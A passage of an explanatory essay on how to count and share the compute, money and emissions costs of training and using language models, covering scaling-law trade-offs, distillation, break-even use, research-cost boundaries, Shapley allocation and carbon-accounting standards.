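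In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer instead reduces the lifetime total by 17%. In another, the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text instead saves 28%.

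Developers have gone much further than this. Zhao and Ren (2026) give the example of Llama 3 8B in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. By the 6ND estimate, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 5.88 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, although Chinchilla is nearly nine times as large. In use, Llama 3 8B needs about a ninth as much computation per token as Chinchilla.

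### Two models with the same predicted loss

The size of such savings depends on the constants in the loss formula, and Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of dots in a graph and fitted the formula again. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the second problem. Their own constants, which imply about 20, are

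L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. At that loss, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14%. With 30 billion parameters, the second term rises to 0.1094, so the third term has to fall to 0.0473 to reach the same loss. That takes about 4.98 trillion tokens.

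Training the larger model takes 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the smaller one takes 8.97 × 10²³. In use, the smaller model saves 2 × 40 billion, or 8 × 10¹⁰, FLOP per token. The break-even count is

(8.97 − 5.88) × 10²³ / (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.9 trillion tokens.

| Tokens processed in use | Total for 70 billion parameters (10²³ FLOP) | Total for 30 billion parameters (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 9.0 |
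| 1 trillion | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 3.9 trillion | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 trillion | 19.9 | 15.0 |

If we ignore the prompts, the models break even after nearly 10 billion responses of 400 tokens each, the length in Mistral AI's figures. A service that processes a billion tokens a day would take more than ten years to reach that number, while one that processes 10 billion tokens a day would take about 13 months.

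Shrinking the model further soon requires much more training. The same formula gives 76 trillion training tokens for a model with 15 billion parameters. That model would have to process about 200 trillion tokens after training before its total compute fell to that of the 30-billion-parameter model. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of training text brings the predicted loss down to 1.974. A model with 30 billion parameters reaches this loss with the least total compute of any size if it will process about 18 trillion tokens after training.

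### How far to trust the break-even count

With the original constants, even before rounding, the 30-billion-parameter model needs only about 3.1 trillion tokens to match the larger one. It then takes less computation both to train and to use, so there is no break-even count. The two sets of constants differ mainly in the predicted benefit of extra text.

The choice of training runs can matter even more. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits of the same formula to two differently chosen sets of runs on Wikipedia text. The constant A is about 4.26 million for one set and 239 for the other. Differences in the exponents can offset some of this gap within the range of the data, but not far beyond it.

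The 30-billion-parameter model trains on about 166 tokens per parameter, while almost all the runs behind the Chinchilla formula used fewer than about 100. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to test whether the formula holds at higher ratios. The loss kept falling with more text, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for larger ones, but it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. The 30-billion-parameter model might therefore need more than 4.98 trillion tokens. If it needed 6 trillion, about 20% more, the break-even count would rise by about 60%, to 6.2 trillion.

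Hardware limits, however, lower the number of uses at which a smaller model becomes cheaper. A model can read a whole prompt at once, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle while it waits for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues therefore assumed that chips run at 50% of capacity in training and when reading prompts, but at only 1% when generating. For 2 trillion tokens of use, they compared a Chinchilla-style model of 70 billion parameters with the best alternatives of equal quality. The Chinchilla-style model took only 1.3% more FLOP than the model with the lowest FLOP total, but it cost 36% more than the cheapest model.

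If a FLOP costs 50 times as much in generation as in training, the break-even count in the worked example falls from 3.9 trillion generated tokens to about 77 billion. The 1% figure is an extreme, because a busy provider can keep its chips better occupied by processing many requests together. At 10% of capacity, the break-even count would be about 770 billion tokens, still a fifth of the count based on FLOP alone.

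All these comparisons treat two models with the same loss as equally useful. In Sardana and colleagues' experiments, loss was a good predictor of the average score on a large set of tests. They also assumed that people would use both models equally, though a smaller model answers faster and might attract more users.

### Many attempts at each question

People increasingly have language models try a question many times and keep the best answer, which multiplies Q by the number of attempts. If the two models in the worked example made 100 attempts at every question, they would break even after about 96 million questions instead of nearly 10 billion. But a smaller model can make more attempts with the same computation, so people should choose the model and the number of attempts together.

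*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, the April 2026 paper that recommends small models with long training under heavy use, chooses N, D and the number of attempts k together. It sets separate limits on training computation, 6ND, and on the computation per token across all k attempts, 2Nk. A question counts as solved if any attempt is right. With a limit of 2 billion FLOP per token, a model with 37 million parameters gets about 27 attempts and one with 901 million gets only one. If each of the small model's attempts has a 5% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 is right is about 75%. The large model would need about a 75% chance of being right on its single attempt to match that.

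Using the average success rate to predict the benefit of repeated attempts can be misleading. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest will still solve only half after a second attempt, not the 75% expected if it had a 50% chance on every question each time. One of the paper's two forecasting methods therefore estimates how the chance of success varies between questions. The other extends the Chinchilla formula with a term that shrinks as k grows.

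The researchers fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from earlier work, and the researchers trained the other 21 on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. To test the forecasts, they fitted the methods to the 85 earlier models alone and predicted the results of the new ones. The extended Chinchilla formula had an average error of 2.8%, and the other method had an average error of 8.4%. Both predicted somewhat better results than the new models achieved.

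The best models with extra training beat the best Chinchilla-style models on all eight tests at the same training and use budgets. These are four of the results:

| Test | Best model with extra training | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% | 0.07% |

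On LAMBADA, the winning model had 37 million parameters and the Chinchilla-style model had 455 million. Both had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train the smaller model on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion. The smaller model's advantage on the science questions means little in practice, because both models failed almost all of them.

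The researchers also trained the models further on three of the tasks. The forecast best ratio of text to parameters was then somewhat lower, though still higher than under the Chinchilla rule, and the best models trained on extra text still beat the best Chinchilla-style models on all three tasks. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best models trained on extra text solved 66.8% after one kind of further training, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model.

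All the trained models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the paper's forecasts for training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP are a long extrapolation. The paper also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that someone can tell which attempt that is. This is realistic for computer-checked proofs or programs with good tests, but for an essay or a medical question, choosing among 27 answers may be as hard as writing one. The paper sets separate budgets for training and use and doesn't add them up over a model's lifetime, so it shows which model is best at a given intensity of use but not how many questions a model must answer to justify the compute used to train it.

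### Who pays for the teacher?

Small models can also learn from larger ones through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. Whether distillation saves computation depends on how much of the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total.

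Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They compared distillation with ordinary training under four ways of counting computation. All four count the student's own training. One counts nothing else, one adds the teacher's training, one adds the computation the teacher does to produce its probabilities, and one adds both.

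In an invented example, a student model with 1 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 2 billion. The teacher trained on 400 billion tokens, and the student trains on 100 billion. Ordinary training would need 200 billion tokens, or 12 × 10²⁰ FLOP, to bring the student to the same loss.

| Teacher costs that count | Total for distillation (10²⁰ FLOP) | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Distillation |
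| Producing the probabilities | 10 | Distillation |
| Training | 54 | Ordinary training |
| Both | 58 | Ordinary training |

The student, the teacher and the loss are the same in every row, so the ranking reverses only because the rows count the teacher's training differently. Busbridge and colleagues found the same reversal. When they counted the teacher's training, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation at every budget they considered. When the teacher already existed, or had enough other uses to justify training it, distillation did better up to a certain amount of computation, beyond which ordinary training caught up.

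This threshold rises with the size of the student, but larger students also need better teachers. In one set of experiments, students with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with ordinary training. Students with 1.82 billion parameters did better only with teachers that had taken 10²¹ FLOP to train. A teacher can also be too good, because a much weaker student can't imitate it well.

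Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distillation takes about three-quarters as much computation as ordinary training to bring a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4, and about half as much to bring one with 10 billion parameters to 2.2. They say these figures include all the teacher's computation. But their own results show that distillation never saves computation when all of it is included, so the figures presumably leave out the teacher's training.

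One teacher can train many students if its owner stores the probabilities. In the invented example, training the teacher and computing its probabilities takes 52 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and each student takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP less than it would with ordinary training. Distillation therefore uses less compute in total once there are at least nine students. The number of students decides which method uses less compute, just as the number of uses decides which single model does.

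The best teacher also depends on which computation is counted. If only the teacher's training counts, the best teacher follows the usual Chinchilla balance between model size and training data. If only producing the probabilities counts, the best teacher is a small model trained on as much data as possible. When Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best design under that second rule, they got a teacher trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, the most their search allowed and more than 6,000 times as many as Llama 3 8B had. Training on that many tokens is impractical, and cryptographers get equally impractical attacks when they leave out precomputation.

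### When nobody knows how much use there will be

The company choosing between 70 billion and 30 billion parameters has to decide before it knows Q. Zhao and Ren separate two things it might want to know, the expected saving and the chance of saving anything. The expected saving from the smaller model is

(saving per token) × (expected number of tokens) − (extra training cost).

The chance that the smaller model saves compute is the probability that use passes the break-even count. This chance can be low even when the average saving is positive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model processes only 1 trillion tokens and a 20% chance that it processes 30 trillion. Average use is then 6.8 trillion tokens, which is above the break-even count of 3.9 trillion. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP on average, but it has only a 20% chance of saving anything.

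A 70% chance of 5 trillion tokens and a 30% chance of half a trillion give an average of 3.65 trillion. In this case, the smaller model will probably save computation, but on average it uses slightly more than the larger one. A company that trains many models can go by the average because its gains and losses will tend to even out, while a company that can afford to train only one might reasonably care more about the chance of a loss.

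Sometimes the decision can wait, as in computer science's ski-rental problem, where a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for b dollars without knowing how many days the season will last. According to *Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (2020), the best fixed rule is to rent for the first b − 1 days and buy on day b. If skis cost $10, someone who skis for nine days or fewer pays only the rent, which is the cheapest option. Someone who skis for longer pays $9 in rent and $10 for the skis, when buying on the first day would have cost $10. The rule therefore never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight.

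No other fixed day gives a better guarantee for every price of skis, because the season might end on the day the skier buys. Choosing the day at random, with suitable probabilities, does better on average. According to *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025), the expected cost is then at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

A company that already runs the 70-billion-parameter model is in much the same position as the skier. It has already used the compute to train that model, so replacing it has to save the full 8.97 × 10²³ FLOP of training the smaller one, which takes 11.2 trillion more tokens instead of 3.9 trillion. By the ski-rental rule, the company should keep the larger model for 11.2 trillion tokens and then train the smaller one. If demand ends just after the switch, the company has used 2.47 × 10²⁴ FLOP when 1.57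 × 10²⁴ would have been enough, a ratio of 1.57. The ratio is below 2 because running the smaller model also takes compute, so even a company that knew future demand couldn't have avoided all of the running compute.

The guarantee of paying at most twice the best cost assumes that renting requires no upfront payment. A company with no model would first have to train the 70-billion-parameter one, which could push the ratio above 2 in other cases. It could avoid this by paying another company per token until it has spent enough to justify training its own model. The rule also assumes that the cost of training stays the same. If it falls every year, the company has a reason to wait longer.

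Using a forecast of demand can improve on the basic rule, but relying on a wrong forecast can cost more. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) describes a method with an adjustable number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The method costs at most 1 + λ times as much as the best choice if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times as much if it is wrong. With λ at one-half and skis at $10, the skier buys on day 5 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 20 if it is for a short one. The skier then spends at most 1.5 times as much as the best choice would cost if the forecast is right, but could spend almost 3 times as much if it is wrong.

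Newer versions of the problem use forecasts that express uncertainty. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* starts from the probability that the skier will pass the break-even point, the same quantity that Zhao and Ren calculate for language models. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) uses a probability for every possible length of the season. These probabilities describe demand better than any single number when a company's product will probably fail but might become very popular.

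## Which costs belong on the bill, and how should they be shared?

A developer that knows exactly how much work its model has done can still report very different costs per use, depending on which spending it includes in the one-time cost F, how long it counts uses, and whether it assigns every use the same share of F.

### Beyond the final run

People usually take a model's training cost to mean the cost of the final run, which sets the parameters that the company releases. A fuller account could also include:

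- runs that failed, and models that the company never released
- smaller experiments to choose the model's design
- collecting, cleaning or generating the training data
- manufacturing the chips
- the pay of researchers and engineers
- earlier models that contributed methods or data.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the DeepSeek-V3 language model took 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made it, estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. A rental price normally covers the purchase of the chips, so adding the purchase separately would count it twice.

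Final runs take a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that part for three companies:

| Company | Research computing, one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

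MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from details of the released models and assumptions about chip prices and how fully the companies used their chips. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train.

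If DeepSeek's final run made up a similar share of its research computing, the total would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. Including research also raises the number of uses needed to break even. If the million spent on toy system A paid only for a final run, and that run was a tenth of the research cost, A's one-time cost rises to 10 million and it needs 999,900 uses to catch up with B instead of 99,900.

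Counting experiments as well as the final training run can also reverse the ranking of two models. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's experiments and final run together probably used more computation than GPT-4.5's.

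Staff pay adds to the bill too. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI paid the people who ran its products about $1 billion over four months of 2025. The estimate assumes that 40% of pay went to running products and the rest to research, which would put research pay at another $1.5 billion.

The best-documented case is BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, list its emissions under four boundaries:

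| What counts | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|
| Electricity the chips used while computing in the final run | 24.7 |
| Also idle machines and shared equipment | 39.3 |
| Also manufacturing the hardware | 50.5 |
| Also experiments, failed runs and testing | 123.8 |

The widest boundary gives a total five times that of the narrowest, and the gap can be much larger for other models. The final training run caused about half of the emissions of the OLMo language models, but only 4% of those of Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. ISO 14044, the international standard for environmental accounting of products, allows only minor items to be left out, typically those below 1% of energy or mass. Research that uses 50% to 96% of the energy must therefore be counted.

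### Should failed runs count?

Suppose a training run costs $10 million and one run in four succeeds. A company then needs four runs on average, so a working model costs it $40 million on average. Counting only the successful run leaves out the $30 million spent on failed runs. Those runs should be counted because the company learned from them what not to build and had no way to skip them.

A company that has to invent the method spends $40 million. A competitor who learns which method worked can skip the others, and may get the same model for $10 million. Anyone who has the finished parameters can copy the file for almost nothing. Each figure is the right cost of "making" the system for a company in that position.

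Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies trailing the leaders save on experiments in this way. If they do, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The cost of research on earlier models is harder to assign. Sevilla and colleagues ask whether the cost of GPT-5 should include research on o1 and o3, the reasoning models that came before it. Some of that research surely helped. But suppose a company spends $10 million on research for each of three generations, and charges each generation for its own research and all the research before it. The bills are $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, or $60 million in total, although the company spent only $30 million. To avoid counting the same research more than once, the company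 has to divide its cost among the generations that used it, just as it divides the cost of one model among that model's uses.

### How long does a model last?

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimated what OpenAI earned from all its products in those four months, since the company doesn't publish figures for single models. Sales came to about $6 billion and the computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 probably didn't repay its development cost while it was the leading model.

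At $2 billion every four months, repayment would have taken ten months. But once Sevilla and colleagues subtracted the costs of staff, marketing and administration, almost nothing remained of the $2 billion.

The choice of four months of research is arbitrary, as they point out, and so is the choice of four months of sales. Models often stay in service after a better one appears. OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o, an older model, at the time. Bashir and colleagues measured the time from release to retirement or replacement and found about 13 months for Claude 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4.

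Developers retire a model when a better one comes along, not because it wears out, and they can't know in advance when that will be. Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a cautious estimate and correcting it later. Suppose a model costs $24 million and the company expects it to serve a billion requests a month for 24 months. Each request is then assigned a tenth of a cent of that cost. If the company retires the model after 12 months, half of the cost is still unassigned, and the company has to raise the figure to a fifth of a cent for every request, including those already reported.

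Many companies also keep training a model after its release. Suppose the company in this example keeps the model but spends $6 million on an update after a year. It could add that to the $12 million still to be assigned, and assign 0.15 cents to each later request. It could also treat the updated version as a new model, and assign 0.2 cents to each request in the first year and 0.05 cents to each in the second. There is no standard for choosing between these methods, and although both assign the full $30 million, only the second makes the update look like a large gain in efficiency.

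For the most heavily used models, these choices matter less. Bashir and colleagues calculated training's share of the emissions per request for a model that takes about 45,000 megawatt-hours to train:

| Requests per day | 10 million | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share if only the final run counts | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Share if all development counts | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

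Both rows include some of the emissions from making the hardware. At 2.5 billion requests a day, halving the model's lifetime would raise the shares to about 11% and 40%. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that report their emissions, recommends collecting data on running costs first, because training adds relatively little to each use of a popular model. Outsiders usually can't check the division because developers, according to the framework, treat the total number of tokens a model processes as a commercial secret.

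### One request can be larger than another

Dividing training cost by the number of requests assigns the same share to a one-word answer as to a long conversation. Bashir and colleagues compare a request that produces a single token with a conversation of 4,000 tokens, which takes about six times as much energy on the same model. Suppose the two together account for 7 units of training cost. Dividing the cost by requests gives each 3.5 units. Dividing it by time on the chips, if that time is proportional to energy, gives the short request 1 unit and the conversation 6. Dividing it by tokens gives the short request about 0.002 units and the conversation the rest.

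Chip time tracks resource use most closely, but it is the hardest of the three to forecast because the developer has to predict what people will ask as well as how often. Tokens are a compromise for language models, but they have no clear meaning for images or sound.

The effects of these choices multiply. The boundary can change the training cost assigned to one model by a factor of 5, the unit by 6 to 25, and the lifetime by about 2. Two honest reports on the same model could therefore differ by a factor of 60 to 250.

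### Three users and one model

Equal shares seem fair when all users need the same thing. Suppose instead that three people share a model but need different levels of quality. A translator needs a model that costs 30 to train, a lawyer needs one that costs 60, and a chemist needs one that costs 120. The chemist's model can do all three jobs, so they need only that one.

If the group divides the cost equally, each member pays 40. That is 10 more than the translator would pay for their own model, so the translator would do better to leave the group.

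Marginal cost is the cost that one more user adds. The translator adds nothing if the other two are already there, and neither does the lawyer. The chemist adds 60, because without the chemist a model costing 60 would have been enough. Charging everyone their marginal cost therefore collects only 60 of the 120.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide the whole cost according to what each user adds. Imagine the three arriving one after another, each paying for whatever the model needs beyond what earlier arrivals have already bought. The bill depends on who comes first, so the method takes the average over every possible order:

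| Order of arrival | Translator | Lawyer | Chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, lawyer, chemist | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Translator, chemist, lawyer | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Lawyer, translator, chemist | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Lawyer, chemist, translator | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Chemist, translator, lawyer | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Chemist, lawyer, translator | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Average | 10 | 25 | 85 |

The averages add up to 120, and nobody's share is larger than it would be alone. In this example, a simpler method gives the same shares. All three split the first 30 equally because they all need it, the lawyer and the chemist split the next 30, and the chemist covers the last 60.

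When every use is alike, the Shapley value is an equal share of the total cost. In any order of arrival, the first use is charged the one-time cost F and the later uses are charged none of it. Each of the n uses comes first in 1/n of the possible orders, so its average charge is F/n. The formula for amortized cost, F/n + c, therefore gives each use its Shapley value, as long as the uses need the same system. Charging all of F to the first use counts only one order of arrival.

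The method needs a figure for what it would have cost to serve each possible group of users. Those figures are easy to make up for the translator, the lawyer and the chemist, but nobody knows what the developer of a real model would have built for a different set of customers.

### One base model, several products

Companies often train one large base model and then adapt it for different products. The cost of each adaptation clearly belongs to that product, but the cost of the base model has no obvious owner. (A teacher model with many students raises the same question.)

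Suppose a base model costs $90 million and supports three products. Over their lifetimes, a chat assistant answers 8 billion requests, a coding tool 1.9 billion and a medical tool 100 million.

| Rule for the base model | Chat assistant | Coding tool | Medical tool | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per request | $72 million | $17.1 million | $0.9 million | $90 million |
| Shapley value, counting each product as one user | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million | $90 million |
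| The same, if a $9 million base would do for the medical tool | $43.5 million | $43.5 million | $3 million | $90 million |
| Marginal cost of each product | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full cost to each product | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million | $270 million |

Splitting the cost equally among requests assigns 0.9 cents to each. If each of the three products bears a third of the cost instead, a chat request carries about 0.4 cents and a medical request 30 cents. Both results are Shapley values, calculated with requests as the users who arrive one by one in the first case and products in the second. Counting products is perhaps more natural when a company is deciding which products to launch, and counting requests when it wants to know what its customers' use has cost. That choice is a judgment about the purpose of the account and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

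The last two rows are common mistakes. Bashir and colleagues describe them for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. If every company that uses Llama 3 reported all the emissions from training it, the total would count those emissions thousands of times. If every company left them out because the model already existed, the total wouldn't include them at all.

### Milk, beef and language models

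Environmental accountants have for decades handled shared costs with life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal and divides them by a "functional unit," a fixed amount of what the product does for its users. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this method to machine learning. To the cost of running the model once, they add a share of the cost of experiments and training, divided across the model's lifetime uses, and a share of the cost of making the hardware, divided by time.

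Joint products are the closest parallel to a base model. A dairy farm, for example, produces milk and beef from the same cows. Suppose it emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and sells 980 tonnes of milk for $400,000 and 20 tonnes of beef for $100,000. Dividing the emissions by weight assigns 980 tonnes to milk and 20 to beef, while dividing them by income assigns 800 tonnes to milk and 200 to beef.

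Under ISO 14044, accountants should avoid dividing impacts between products where they can, for example by widening the study to cover all the products together. If they can't, they should divide by a physical relationship, or failing that, by something like income. Bashir and colleagues find problems with all three methods for base models. The products don't replace one another, so it is unclear what a wider study should include. Dividing physically would require knowing each company's share of all the work the model does, which nobody can observe for a model that anyone can download. Dividing by income requires figures that companies keep secret, and it would make a model look more efficient per use when its owner charged less for that use.

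They suggest two simpler conventions. The developer could report all the training emissions, while its customers report only the emissions from their own use. Or the developer could publish a fixed amount of training emissions for customers to count for each download or request. The industry hasn't adopted either.

Life-cycle assessment also comes in two kinds. An attributional assessment assigns each product a share of the emissions that have occurred. A consequential assessment estimates how a decision would change total emissions. For example, suppose half of a region's power comes from dams, which emit nothing, and half from gas, which emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. An average kilowatt-hour causes 200 grams of emissions. But if the dams already run at full capacity, an extra kilowatt-hour comes entirely from gas and causes 400 grams.

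For a trained model, the consequential figure is usually lower than the attributional one. For one more use of toy system A, the consequential figure is just the running cost, while the attributional figure is the amortized cost. But if the decision is whether to build A, the consequential figure also includes the million for training, because building A would incur it.

### A score for the provider and one for the consumer

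The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has a standard for software emissions that mixes the two kinds of assessment. Its formula is

score = (E × I + M) / R.

E is the electricity used, I the emissions per unit of electricity, M a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R the number of functional units. M depends on how much of the hardware's capacity a program reserves and for how long. If making a server emitted 4,000 kilograms and the server lasts four years, a program that reserves half of it for one year is assigned 500 kilograms. This is an attributional share of past emissions, although the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* is meant to help people make decisions that lower emissions.

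The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025), an early step in extending the standard to AI, recommends treating training much like hardware by including model development in M, the term for embodied emissions. It adds that this needs a clear method for sharing out the emissions, which is harder than for hardware. A server's emissions can be divided over its expected life, but a model has no such obvious divisor because it can serve any number of people at once.

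The version of the SCI for AI specification that the Green Software Foundation ratified in late 2025 has two scores. The foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* explains that the provider score covers development and training, while the consumer score covers running and monitoring the model. The idea is to score builders and users on the emissions that each can reduce.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) also sets out different units for the two scores. The consumer score for a language model is emissions per token processed. For the provider score, a company chooses among emissions per FLOP, per training token and per parameter. None of these units is a number of uses, so the company doesn't have to forecast n, but it also can't add the two scores to get the total emissions per use.

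The choice among the provider's three units can reverse a ranking. Take the two models with equal predicted loss from the comparison of model sizes, and assume that both train on the same hardware and electricity, so that emissions follow FLOP:

| | 70 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.97 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Per training token | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
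| Per parameter | 8.4 × 10¹² | 3.0 × 10¹³ |

The smaller model does better than the larger one per training token, worse per parameter, and equally well per FLOP. It has the better consumer score at any level of use, even though it needs about 3.9 trillion tokens of use to make up for its extra training. A customer who uses this score is in effect counting only running cost.

The standard is still new. Four companies, including Siemens and Schneider Electric, spent the summer of 2026 applying it to their own systems, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp*. One ran its software on someone else's machines and couldn't find out how much power they used.

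### What has a user caused?

Average shares and marginal costs differ most for a user who arrives late. Suppose 1,000 people have each used system A once, so each person's share of its one-time cost of one million is 1,000. When one more person uses it, the share falls to about 999. The newcomer is assigned 999 and the others together are assigned 999 less, so the total one-time cost is still one million. The newcomer's use added only the running cost of 1.

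Charging the newcomer nothing is hard to defend if the question is whose use the million was spent for. The developer spent the money hoping for many users, and the newcomer benefits from it as much as the first user did. If everyone were exempt because the system already existed when they arrived, no one would be charged for any of the million.

Bashir and colleagues include the emissions from making hardware when reporting a model's past emissions, but leave them out when an operator decides which machine should handle the next request, because that decision can't change them. The same distinction works for training. A report on last year's spending should use average shares of the training cost, while a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot one more question should look at the marginal cost, provided the question has no effect on future training.

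### Does heavy use pay for the next model?

That condition may not hold. AI companies train new models because people use the old ones. If more use leads to more training, then the training that a given use causes hasn't happened yet, so the sunk-cost argument doesn't apply to it.

How large the effect is depends on how strongly spending responds to use. Let F now stand for the cost of developing the next model, and suppose that 1% more use of the current model raises F by e percent. The extra spending is then e percent of F, spread over 1% of n additional uses, which gives

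extra development cost per additional use = e × F/n.

If e is 0, companies would train the same models however much people used them, and the marginal cost is just the running cost. If e is 1, training spending grows in proportion to use, so each additional use adds a full average share of the next model's training cost. Choosing between average and marginal shares would then make little practical difference.

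OpenAI's accounts give a rough idea of e. From 2024 to 2025, its sales rose from about $4 billion to $13.1 billion, and its spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Each additional dollar of sales came with about 44 cents of additional spending on research computing. Across all 2025 sales, that spending averaged about 69 cents per dollar. If growth in sales caused all the growth in research spending, e would be 44/69, or about 0.64.

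The true figure could well be lower. Better models attract users, so some of the sales resulted from research rather than prompting it. Competition also drives spending. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, and OpenAI would have needed a successor even if its sales had not grown. Sales also did not provide most of the money. The $2 billion left after paying for computing during GPT-5's four months would have covered only 40% of the $5 billion spent on research before its release, and investors had to supply much of the rest.

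Investors look at how many people use a product. Free requests bring in no money, but they help show that demand is growing. Nearly half of OpenAI's spending on serving users in 2025 went to people who paid nothing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has moved to secure more computing in response to rapidly growing demand. Some of that capacity will be used to answer requests, so this move is only weak evidence about training.

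A single question to a chatbot almost certainly doesn't change a company's training plans, because companies increase training spending in large steps. But if an extra billion requests would lead a company to spend another $5 million on training, each request causes half a cent of spending on average.

Counting this effect creates a new risk of charging a model's development cost twice, once to the previous model's users, whose demand caused it, and again to the new model's users, who benefit from it. For the total to match the money spent, the account has to charge one group or divide the cost between them.

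## Should humans and animals be charged for evolution?

People and animals also owe many of their abilities to evolution. A company has records of what it spent on a model, but evolution went on unplanned for hundreds of millions of years before the first human, and it shaped every living thing. It is hard to say how much of it, if any, belongs in the cost of one person's mind.

### What animals can do at birth

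One argument for charging humans and animals for evolution is that animals are born with abilities they didn't have to learn. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

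On this view, a newborn is more like a pretrained model than like a network with random parameters. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that works over generations and learning as an inner loop that works within one life. Training a network from scratch has to do the job of both loops. If we compare that training only with what a child learns after birth, we leave out the child's outer loop but count the model's equivalent of it.

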